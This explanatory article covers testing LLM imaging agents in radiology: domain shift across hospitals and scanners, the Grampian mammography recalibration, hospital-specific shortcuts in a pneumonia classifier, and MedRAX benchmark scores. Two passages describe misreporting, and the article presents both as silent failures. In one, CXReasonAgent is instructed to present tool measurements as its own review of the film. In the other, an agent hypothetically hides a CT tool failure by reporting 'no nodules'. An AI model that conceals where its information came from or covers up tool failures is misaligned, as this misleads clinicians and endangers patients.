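# LLM agents in clinical imaging: testing multi-step tool use when hospitals and scanners change

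## What an imaging agent is and why hospitals differ

An imaging agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write language) that takes a clinical question about a medical image, calls tools to examine the image, and combines their outputs into an answer or a draft report. The tools are other programs. A classifier scores each disease on a list; a segmenter traces the outline of an organ or a lesion; a report generator drafts text; a record search fetches earlier scans or laboratory results. The answering model is the language model that reads these outputs and gives the final answer. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every call and output and the answer.

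The agent works in a loop, which Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agentic Systems in Radiology*. The model takes in an observation, reasons about what to do next and acts, usually by calling a tool. The result becomes its next observation. The loop stops when the model reaches its goal, hits a critical error or runs out of budget. Because each output becomes part of the input to the next decision, a bad output early in a run matters more than it would in a program that runs once and stops.

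### One chest X-ray, step by step

A doctor viewing a chest X-ray might ask for the cardiothoracic ratio and whether it indicates an enlarged heart. The ratio is the greatest width of the heart divided by the width of the lungs. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026, preprint) describes an agent built for such questions. Its language model first matches the question to one of twelve supported tasks, in this case heart enlargement. It then chooses the type of evidence needed, either a measurement or a marked-up image, and calls the tool. The tool, a deterministic program with no language model, locates the heart and lungs and measures them.

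Say the heart is 250 pixels wide and the lungs 500. The tool returns the two widths, the ratio of 0.50, the cut-off and a conclusion, and the language model turns these into a sentence. If the doctor wants to see the measurement, a second call returns the film with a red line across the heart and a blue one across the lungs.

The cut-off depends on how the radiographer took the film. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the patient's back. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, common for patients who cannot leave their beds, it enters from the front, so the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Lee and colleagues classify a heart as enlarged at a ratio of 0.50 or more on PA films and 0.55 or more on AP films. Our ratio of 0.50 therefore means an enlarged heart on a PA film but a normal one on an AP film, and a wrong view label would reverse the conclusion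 even if the tool had measured both widths perfectly.

The language model in CXReasonAgent never receives the X-ray, only the question, the conversation so far and the tool's output. Lee and colleagues nevertheless instruct it to write as if it had reviewed the film and made the measurements itself, and never to mention that the information came from elsewhere. As a result, nothing in the answer would show the doctor that a ratio was wrong. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that looks the same in form and confidence as a right one.

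With its best language models, more than 99% of the agent's replies agreed with the reference evidence, but that evidence came from the same measuring program that the agent calls. The score therefore measures how accurately the model relays the program's output, whether or not that output is correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may pass on incorrect tool evidence and that nobody has yet established whether it can detect such errors.

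Other designs also give the answering model the image. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, describes a model trained to first examine the chest X-ray, then request up to five optional tool calls, and then answer using both the original image and the tool outputs. Such a model can compare a doubtful measurement with the image, although the measurement came from that same image.

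### Who sets the order of the steps

In a fixed pipeline, the developers choose the steps and their order. Bluethgen and colleagues outline one for lung cancer screening that retrieves earlier CT scans, aligns them with the new one, runs a nodule detector, waits for a radiologist to review the result, assigns a standard risk category and fills in a report template. The steps run in that order for every patient, so a tester can list them beforehand and check each one.

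In a second design, the model chooses which tools to use. *RadAgent* (2026) describes an agent for chest CT with ten tools and a checklist of nine areas to examine. At each step the model picks the next diagnostic question and a tool to answer it, then updates its memory, and it continues until it has enough for a report. MedRAX, an earlier chest X-ray agent, also works in a loop. X-Ragent allows only a single round of optional tool calls. On a benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues found that it called optional tools on 64.9% of the questions that its untrained base model had got wrong and on 43.6% of those that the base model had got right. Its developers wanted this selective use of tools, but it makes testing harder, because two similar films may lead to different sequences of tool calls and an error in one tool can change which tool runs next.

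Several models can also share the work. *CXRAgent* (2025) uses a director to coordinate tools, evidence checks and a team of models. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of clinical agents. Among the studies that used several cooperating models, 45% passed work from one model to the next, 36% put a supervisor in charge and 9% had the models vote. These percentages are based on few studies, since the review covered only twenty in all.

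The evidence for all three designs is recent, and much of it consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026 that report tests on public datasets. Of the same twenty studies, 65% used synthetic or curated data and none was a prospective multicentre trial. Yi and colleagues also report that combining cross-checks among several models with retrieval of reference material reduced invented findings to nearly zero in controlled experiments. They add that nobody has tested whether such results hold for other institutions, scanners or patients.

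### The measures

Five measures recur in tests of imaging tools.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
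- Calibration is the match between scores and reality: of the patients whom a well-calibrated tool scores at 80%, about 80% have the disease.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on diseased cases and the accuracy on healthy cases.

The last of these, balanced accuracy, keeps a program from scoring well just by always giving the most common answer. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

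AUROC can miss problems that arise when a tool moves to a new hospital or scanner, because it depends only on how the tool ranks patients. For example, a new scanner might produce slightly brighter images that raise every patient's score by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but many healthy patients would now score above the alarm threshold, and specificity would fall. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss this. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore treat clinical validity as dependent on the threshold, the calibration, how common the disease is and the developers' intended use.

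### How one hospital's data differ from another's

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls this dataset shift and classifies it by what changes. In the paper's notation, Z is the patient's real anatomy, X is the image (an imperfect measurement of that anatomy) and Y is the label that a tool should predict. P(X|Z) is the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces.

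Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), so the same body yields a different image. *RadEdit* (2023) attributes it to differences in the scanner's manufacturer, hardware and software or in the imaging protocol, and lists resolution, contrast, patient position and markings on the image among the features that vary. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour tool trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI and then used with a hospital's ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners.

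When the patient mix changes, so does P(Z), the distribution of anatomy among patients. In the same example, most patients in the training data were older, and their brains differ in size and appearance from those of a younger clinic population. The mix can also change over time at a single hospital, as in the case described in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), where a pandemic brings in patients with a new disease.

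Disease frequency, P(Y), differs too. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) notes that lung nodules are more common in polluted cities than in the countryside. This affects how many of a detector's alarms are true. If 200 of 1,000 patients have nodules, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 of them and 80 people without nodules, so 69% of its alarms are true. If only 20 of 1,000 patients have nodules, it flags 18 of them and 98 people without nodules, so about 16% of its alarms are true, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

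Labelling practice is a change in P(Y|X): two sites would give the same image different labels. One centre may use a different grading scale, or have trainees do the labelling where another has senior radiologists. If a hospital applied the 0.50 cut-off to every chest film, whatever the view, it would disagree with CXReasonAgent about every AP film with a ratio between 0.50 and 0.55. (Castro and colleagues have a further type, manifestation shift, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body.)

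All four can reach both parts of an agent, by different routes.

| Kind of shift | Effect on the tools | Effect on the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Direct: every tool that reads the image receives altered input | Direct if the model receives the image; otherwise only through the tool outputs |
| Patient mix | Direct: unfamiliar anatomy | Through the image, and through unfamiliar histories and records in the text |
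| Disease frequency | Scores no longer match real probabilities | The model may give an alarm too much or too little weight |
| Labelling practice | Outputs follow the old site's definitions | Words such as "enlarged" may mean something else in local reports |

Different kinds of shift need different remedies, so it matters which has occurred. If the disease frequency at the new site is known, developers can correct for it. Castro and colleagues argue that a new patient mix need not do harm if the training data covered such patients, but there is no guarantee for kinds of patient missing from those data. They see no clear solution to differences in labelling other than calibrating the labels or labelling again. The kinds of shift are also hard to tell apart from a tool's outputs. If a classifier starts flagging 12% of films instead of 8%, disease may have become more common or the scanner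 may have changed. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), these two changes can affect outputs in much the same way, and recalibrating for disease frequency assumes that nothing else has shifted.

Chest X-ray agents are particularly vulnerable to differences between hospitals because several of them rely on the same data. *EviAgent* (2026) screens films with a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one hospital in Boston. Lee and colleagues also used films from that collection. Wang and colleagues took much of their training data from it, using only PA views. The AP films taken at the bedside in intensive care units differ greatly from those PA views.

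### How errors add up

Suppose an answer needs three steps, each of which is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of cases. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 85%, when no patient has more than one error, to 95%, when all the errors fall on the same 5% of patients. If a new scanner lowered each step's accuracy to 85%, all three steps would be right in 61.4% of cases with independent errors, and the possible range would be 55% to 85%.

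In imaging, errors tend to coincide because the tools share an input. If a patient is turned to one side or has not breathed in fully, every tool receives the same poor film. Tools may also depend on one another. X-Ragent's measuring program calculates the cardiothoracic ratio, lung asymmetry and any shift of the chest's contents, and a badly traced outline could make more than one of these measurements inaccurate.

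When tools' errors coincide, more runs come out wholly right, as the arithmetic above shows, but the wrong runs are harder to catch. Suppose two tools answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and disagreement exposes nearly every error. If their errors coincide completely, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and comparing their answers exposes none of the errors. Agreement between tools is therefore weak evidence that they are right when one bad scan could have caused all of them to err.

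The calculation also applies to the steps, and the final answer can be more or less accurate than they are. Some errors don't affect the answer. A wrong view label makes no difference for a patient whose ratio is 0.42, because that is normal in either view. A later step may also correct an error, as when an answering model that has the image rightly ignores a measurement that doesn't match it.

A later step can also spread an earlier error. Wang and colleagues show a case in which their model chose the right option until it received a lung asymmetry measurement that did not apply to that type of film. The measurement implied that one lung had little more than a third of the other's area, and the model switched to a wrong option. When they withheld measurements for 613 films with a side-on or otherwise unusual view, nine answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. These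 changes are too few to rule out chance, and most answers stayed the same, so the bad measurements usually made no difference.

Agents can also introduce errors by rewording a finding. Bluethgen and colleagues imagine a radiologist reporting a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for another CT in three to six months. One agent shortens this to a ground-glass nodule, for which the interval is six to twelve months, and the next writes "12 mm pulmonary opacity", which leads to no clear recommendation. They also list a case in which a CT tool visibly fails and an agent hides the failure by reading the output as "no nodules".

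### Three separate questions

When an imaging agent moves to a new hospital, one question is whether the tool still works. Answering it requires comparing the tool's outputs with trusted diagnoses for patients from the new site. Baydili and colleagues note that performance may fall with new populations and at new institutions, but the size of any drop has to be measured.

A high score for the tool doesn't show whether the agent detects the tool's failures, because the score doesn't describe the cases the tool gets wrong. To find out, a tester has to give the agent faulty tool outputs and read the trajectories to see whether it flags them, works around them or repeats them.

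If the agent doesn't notice an error, the radiologist who reads its answer might. But Bluethgen and colleagues list overreliance as a risk, giving the example of a radiologist who misses a fracture after the software has called the film normal. The hospital might also notice if it monitors the system's results, but Castro and colleagues point out that images in routine use arrive without confirmed diagnoses, which makes it difficult or impossible to tell how well the tool is working.

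Assurance means evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It requires an answer to all three questions. An agent might have good assurance for drafting reports on upright chest films from one model of scanner but none for bedside films in intensive care, even though the same software runs in both places. A hospital also can't establish assurance by combining separate certificates for the language model and each tool. Baydili and colleagues argue that when a system chains together models, data sources, tools and people, evaluation should address the reliability of the whole system. Bluethgen and colleagues cite a supporting study by Bedi and co-workers, in which choosing the best individual components for a system of several cooperating models made overall performance worse because information flowed badly between those components.

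## Imaging tools moved to a new hospital or an upgraded machine

An agent that calls a classifier inherits the classifier's errors, so its testers need to know how single tools behave when the hospital or scanner changes. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran a commercial breast-screening tool called Mia on three years of mammograms (breast X-rays) from NHS Grampian, the public health service around Aberdeen in Scotland (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023). They found that a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women whom Mia would have called back for further tests, even though Mia itself had not changed.

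### The Grampian upgrade

Mia takes the four standard images from a screening visit and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score at or above the threshold means the woman should come back for more tests, which screening services call recall. The recall rate is the share of women they call back. (In machine-learning papers, "recall" instead means sensitivity.) Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed Mia, supplied a threshold of 0.1117.

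The evaluation covered 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019. Human readers had already decided every case, so the Mia software did not affect anyone's care. Kheiron ran Mia without seeing the diagnoses. Academic analysts then compared Mia's scores with the diagnoses in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

At Kheiron's threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service actually recalled. The threshold caused the excess recalls, since Mia's AUROC of 0.95 means it ranked women with cancer above most of those without. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five Grampian machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the model Grampian used, the Selenia Dimensions. The only Hologic machine that the paper names from Mia's earlier calibration is the older Lorad Selenia.

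Kheiron then used 16,204 screens from the team to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped abruptly on four of the machines, each at a different date. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, which was recorded in the image headers (technical data stored with each image). Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% under the new one. The first human reader's monthly rate hardly changed, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

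The staggered dates are good evidence that the upgrade was responsible. The team estimates that engineers upgraded one machine in September 2016 and the other three between February and May 2019, and it had images up to March 2020. A change in the local population or in the readers' habits would not have affected each machine in the month it was upgraded.

It is less clear which change in the upgrade was responsible. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues mention only several enhancements that might affect the images. The version number is also in doubt, because Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, attribute the effect to a later release, 1.10.0.412, which raised the X-ray dose for thinner breasts and offered a new way of drawing the skin edge. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues took their version numbers from the headers of the images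 in question, so their paper is the more direct source.

### How an upgrade moves a score

Before a radiologist reads an image, software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that AI companies build their products for these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. A new version of the processing software can therefore cause acquisition shift by changing a tool's input, even when the patient, the detector and the dose stay the same.

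People may not notice a change in the images. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change in the Grampian images as "hardly visible to the human eye". But a neural network calculates its score from the pixel values, and a slight change in sharpness across a whole image can alter many of them.

If all the scores rise together, the AUROC stays the same but healthy patients cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2938, the tool would flag a healthy woman whose score rose from 0.25 to 0.38. Something like this happened to thousands of healthy women in Grampian.

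The conditions for such a shift are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024. Each of the seven models had between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose. Among 26 Hologic machines that one physics department had followed since 2011, between two and six software versions were in use at any one time. Mackenzie and colleagues took the settings from images of a test object and did not run any AI on them, so the audit doesn't show how many of these differences would change a tool's scores. They also warn that a hospital sometimes can't reverse an upgrade after discovering that it has harmed an AI tool.

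### What resetting the threshold achieved

Kheiron replaced its single local threshold with two, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. It chose each threshold p to minimise |TPR(p) − 1 + FPR(p)|, where TPR, the true positive rate, is sensitivity and FPR, the false positive rate, is one minus specificity. This makes sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible.

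De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested the result on 45,444 screens that were not used to set the thresholds. Routine screening had found 303 cancers in these screens.

| | Mia, Kheiron's original threshold | Mia, one threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
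| False alarms | 21,631 | 5,619 | 2,185 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The new thresholds removed about 16,000 false alarms, but Mia also missed 21 cancers it would otherwise have flagged. Its recall rate was still more than twice the human reader's, and above the 9% that British standards accept for a service with two readers and an arbiter. This is partly because the rule balances sensitivity against specificity without accounting for how rare cancer is. When fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, even a specificity of 87.6% yields about twenty false alarms for every cancer found. But Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds, after the human readers had cleared them.

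Recalibration also needs data that a hospital may not have. The images taken after the upgrade contained so few cancers that the team had to add 35 more from one machine, and it relaxed its requirement that healthy women have three years of clear follow-up. The final calibration set for the new software held 97 cancers. At Grampian's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, a service would need about 12,000 screens to collect that many. Until then, it would have to use the wrong threshold or switch the tool off. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues expect that many centres would lack the data or expertise to recalibrate the tool themselves.

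### Later results from Grampian

The same service used a newer version of Mia in live screening between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this study, called GEMINI. Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study. Kheiron advised recalibrating Mia before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older Grampian data. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. The difference could be due to chance or to a software change before the study began. The thresholds held up tolerably, but keeping the machines unchanged made this an easier test than the one Mia had failed before.

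Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's results. When Mia flagged a woman whom they had decided not to recall, senior readers looked again. This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine reading had detected. They dismissed the other 1,290 flags, more than half of them because an earlier mammogram looked much the same. Mia had no access to earlier mammograms. Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds.

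A high false alarm rate can be tolerable when experienced people with better information check each alarm. In GEMINI, a coding error in an old computer system kept images from 4,992 women from reaching Mia, a failure that no accuracy figure would reveal.

### Current tools at several sites

The threshold problem also occurs in tools other than Mia. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study led by Google researchers, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google mammography tool on past screens from 115,973 women at five English services. With cancers that appeared up to 39 months later included, the tool had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. Performance was broadly consistent across machines from three manufacturers but differed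 between two Hologic models. The tool recalled 6.3% of women screened on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model that had caused problems for Mia in Grampian.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the tool at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 women's mammograms soon after they were taken, but clinicians did not use its results in the women's care. The team had set the thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the tool's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services running these sites, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The tool again ranked mammograms as well as it had on the older images, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the old thresholds no longer produced suitable recall rates.

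The team couldn't wait years to learn who had cancer, so it used the recall rate as a guide and aimed to bring the tool within two percentage points of the first reader. After the reset, the tool recalled 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. The first service met the target and the second missed it by more than three points. Kelly and colleagues blame changes since 2016: newer machines, more selective human readers, and a different mix of patients. They expect that moving the threshold can compensate for moderate shifts, but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining. The figures also varied enough from week to week to make a gradual decline hard to spot in routine monitoring.

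Some larger studies report more favourable results. The German study PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those who did not found 5.7, with almost identical recall rates of 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. The figures also measure radiologists and software together, so the recall rate would not show a drop in the software's specificity at one site if radiologists there overruled the extra false alarms.

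The trade news site AuntMinnieEurope reports a less favourable evaluation in *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. At the breast screening unit in Derby and Burton, England, AI software recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than the human readers did. A good result in one programme therefore does not reliably predict the result in another. All of this evidence concerns mammography, and the chest X-ray and CT tools that most imaging agents call need separate tests.

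### A classifier that recognised the hospital

Resetting a threshold helps only if the tool still ranks patients in roughly the right order. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a failure of the ranking itself. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept the Indiana ones for external validation, which means testing on patients from an institution that supplied no development data.

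The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. But the combined score overstated how well the network worked within either training hospital. Its AUROC was only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. The lower score in Indiana is therefore not clear evidence that the tool lost accuracy when it moved.

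This happens because AUROC measures how often a program ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. If we draw one film with pneumonia and one without at random from the combined collection, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A program that used only the hospital would rank all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% or so of pairs, both films come from the same hospital, and the program would rank half of them correctly by chance. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test films and measured 0.861.

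Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the field of view to mark left and right, which differed between hospitals. The token wasn't necessary, though, because many parts of a film were enough on their own. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

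Similar cues existed within a single hospital, Mount Sinai. Its wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines stored films with black and white reversed. A network identified the department correctly in every test case. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable films) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

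To test whether a network would use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is solid evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the margins of error on the two Indiana figures overlap.

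Some of the gap between hospitals may come from labelling, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility. But a token or a processing style predicts disease only while sick patients mostly come from the place that uses it. At a new hospital that link is gone, and moving the threshold cannot correct the predictions because the scores rank patients in the wrong order.

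External validation doesn't catch every misleading cue. Zech and colleagues point out that many films of a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that treats it. A classifier could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at any hospital with similar films but fail in an emergency department, where patients don't have a tube yet.

### What an agent would see

If 5% of 1,000 patients have a disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of the 50 sick patients. At 90% specificity, it also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients, so 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are true. If a scanner upgrade lowers specificity to 80% but leaves sensitivity unchanged, the false alarms double to 190, and only 45 of the 235 alarms (19%) are true.

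An agent sees these patients one at a time, and for each it receives a score and perhaps the word "positive", in the same format as before the upgrade. Someone counting alarms over a month would easily notice the extra 95, but no single output shows whether an alarm is true or false. An agent that had correctly treated an alarm as roughly a one-in-three chance of disease, and continued to do so, would now overestimate the chance of disease in every patient with an alarm.

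Passing on the raw score only partly solves the problem. Under Grampian's final thresholds, a score of 0.35 means recall if the machine ran the old software but not if it ran the new version. To interpret the score, the agent would need the software version and its threshold. A tool could usually fetch the version from the image header. However, Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some entries are missing or wrong, and they found that manufacturers store processing settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers without a key.

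Giving the answering model the image may not help much if people can barely see the change. Earlier scans are more promising. GEMINI's senior readers used them to dismiss many of Mia's flags, and an agent with a record search could fetch them too. But those readers had at least five years' experience and were willing to overrule the software.

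## MedRAX and the benchmarks that test whole agents

Tests of a mammography tool or a pneumonia classifier cover one program at a time. An agent also has to choose which tool to call, what to ask it and how much weight to give the result, and only a test of the whole run covers those choices. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source chest X-ray agent of the same name and ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 questions for testing such agents. Other groups have since rerun MedRAX with newer language models and used the benchmark to test their own agents.

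### Inside MedRAX

The published version of MedRAX uses GPT-4o in the usual loop of observing, reasoning and acting. A run starts with the user's question, any X-rays, and the agent's memory of the earlier conversation. In each round, GPT-4o answers, asks the user for more information or calls a tool. After a tool call, the program adds the reasoning, the tool's name and the result to the memory. The program stops any run that reaches a time limit.

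In one published example, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on a chest X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse). The agent picks the higher-scoring finding and uses a second tool to locate "pleural effusion". That tool returns a box in the lower part of the image. The user then asks for an outline of the worse-affected lung. The agent infers from the box that this is the right lung and calls the segmenter for that lung alone. Each call depends on the one before, so if the classifier had wrongly put effusion first, the second tool would have searched for fluid and the third would have outlined whichever lung the box fell on.

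MedRAX also keeps tool outputs in memory to avoid recomputing them, but a wrong output can then affect every later answer that uses it.

The tools are existing programs, and Fallahpour and colleagues did not retrain them.

| Tool | Program | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (18 findings) | TorchXRayVision | NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest films |
| Segmenter | PSPNet | ChestX-Det: 3,578 NIH films |
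| Segmenter | MedSAM | 1.57 million images with outlines, from ten kinds of imaging |
| Phrase locator | Maira-2 | MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and USMix |
| Report generator | SwinV2 with a BERT decoder | 223,000 reports from CheXpert Plus |
| Question answering | CheXagent | 8.5 million samples covering 35 tasks |
| Question answering | LLaVA-Med | 600,000 captioned biomedical images and 60,000 instruction examples |
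| Image generator | RoentGen | MIMIC-CXR |

The classifier and the phrase locator were both trained on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and the classifier and the PSPNet segmenter were both trained on NIH chest X-rays. Unfamiliar X-rays from a new hospital could therefore make several of these tools fail together.

GPT-4o receives the film as well as the tool outputs, so it can override a tool's output. In another published case, LLaVA-Med misidentified a tube on the film, but MedRAX correctly identified it as a chest tube using its other tools. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that the agent sometimes struggles when tool outputs conflict, especially over subtle patterns, and that it has no robust way to express uncertainty.

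### ChestAgentBench and its scores

The questions come from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of teaching cases run by the European Society of Radiology. Fallahpour and colleagues selected 675 chest cases with X-rays and full write-ups. For each case, they had GPT-4o write five six-choice questions, each testing a different combination of skills such as locating a finding, comparing the two lungs and choosing a diagnosis. They required the written findings and discussion to support the correct option. A quality check removed questions with unsupported answers or missing information, leaving 2,500 of a possible 3,375.

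A program extracts the chosen letter from each reply and counts the correct answers. Random guessing would score about 17%. In 2025, MedRAX scored 63.1%, GPT-4o without tools scored 56.4%, and Llama-3.2-90B, a general model that accepts images, scored 57.9%. The specialised medical models scored far lower, CheXagent at 39.5% and LLaVA-Med at 28.7%. MedRAX uses both as tools, so its answering model received output from models that did worse on this test than it did alone.

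Those scores are now out of date. Wang and colleagues report 71.7% for X-Ragent on the full set. In the preprint *EGSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) divided the benchmark by patient and tested MedRAX with seven newer models on 499 of the questions. They also tested their own addition, EGSE, which gives the agent written procedures distilled from earlier runs.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
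| GPT-4o alone | 2,500 | 56.4% |
| MedRAX with GPT-4o | 2,500 | 63.1% |
| X-Ragent | 2,500 | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash alone | 499 | 70.8% |
| MedRAX with Qwen3.7-Flash | 499 | 73.8% |
| MedRAX with GPT-6 Astra | 499 | 82.4% |
| MedRAX with GPT-6 Astra and EGSE | 499 | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement in MedRAX seems to come from better language models. Replacing Qwen3.7-Flash with GPT-6 Astra added 8.6 points, while giving Qwen3.7-Flash the tools added only three, or about 15 questions. On 499 questions, chance can move a single score by about four points in either direction. The real margin is wider because the questions cover only 122 patients, and a model that misreads a film may get several questions wrong. The tools may still help, but the three-point gain is weak evidence that they do.

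A net gain can also hide many lost answers. X-Ragent beats its untrained base model by 16.6 points. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report imply that it correctly answered about 610 questions the base model had got wrong, but missed about 190 the base model had got right.

### What the score omits

Doctors write up cases for Eurorad because the cases teach something, but a hospital's consecutive patients include many with normal films or routine findings. Without such patients, a tester can't work out how many of an agent's alarms would be false. The format also guarantees that one of the six options is correct, whereas a radiologist has to come up with the possibilities as well as choose between them.

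The benchmark includes patients' age and sex but not the hospital or scanner, so its score can't reveal domain shift. An agent that is right on 90% of films from one kind of scanner and 50% of films from another would score 80% overall if three quarters of the films came from the first. An agent that is right 80% of the time on both would get the same score. Wang and colleagues could separate the films by view, and X-Ragent scored 72.2% on the 1,887 frontal films and 70.2% on the 613 side-on or otherwise unusual ones.

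An agent also can't gain by abstaining, although declining might be the safer choice in a hospital. If a reply doesn't choose exactly one option, the test program repeats the question up to three times and then marks the answer wrong. An agent that declined 300 questions it couldn't judge would therefore get about 50 fewer right than one that guessed at random.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the questions and answered them, alone and as part of MedRAX. It may favour wording or reasoning that it would itself produce, and it may have the same blind spots when answering as it had when writing. The scores show no obvious advantage, since GPT-4o without tools did slightly worse than Llama, but one comparison can't rule it out. With newer models, training data is also a concern. Wang and colleagues kept the benchmark out of their own training, but Eurorad is a public website, and the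 companies that built the underlying models may have trained them on its case reports.

Finally, the score depends only on the chosen letter, which is called answer-level scoring. Step-level scoring also grades the tool calls and outputs in the trajectory. Li and colleagues warn that a correct answer doesn't certify the reasoning and tool use that produced it, and they grade both. In their tests, the language model that drives the agent is also given the correct answer and rates each step from −1 to 1. With Qwen3.7-Flash, MedRAX's tool steps averaged 0.14. CXRAgent, running on the same model, answered more questions correctly (76.5% against 73.8%), but its tool steps averaged 0.12. The step scores are nearly the same, so they give no sign that CXRAgent's extra correct answers came from better tool use.

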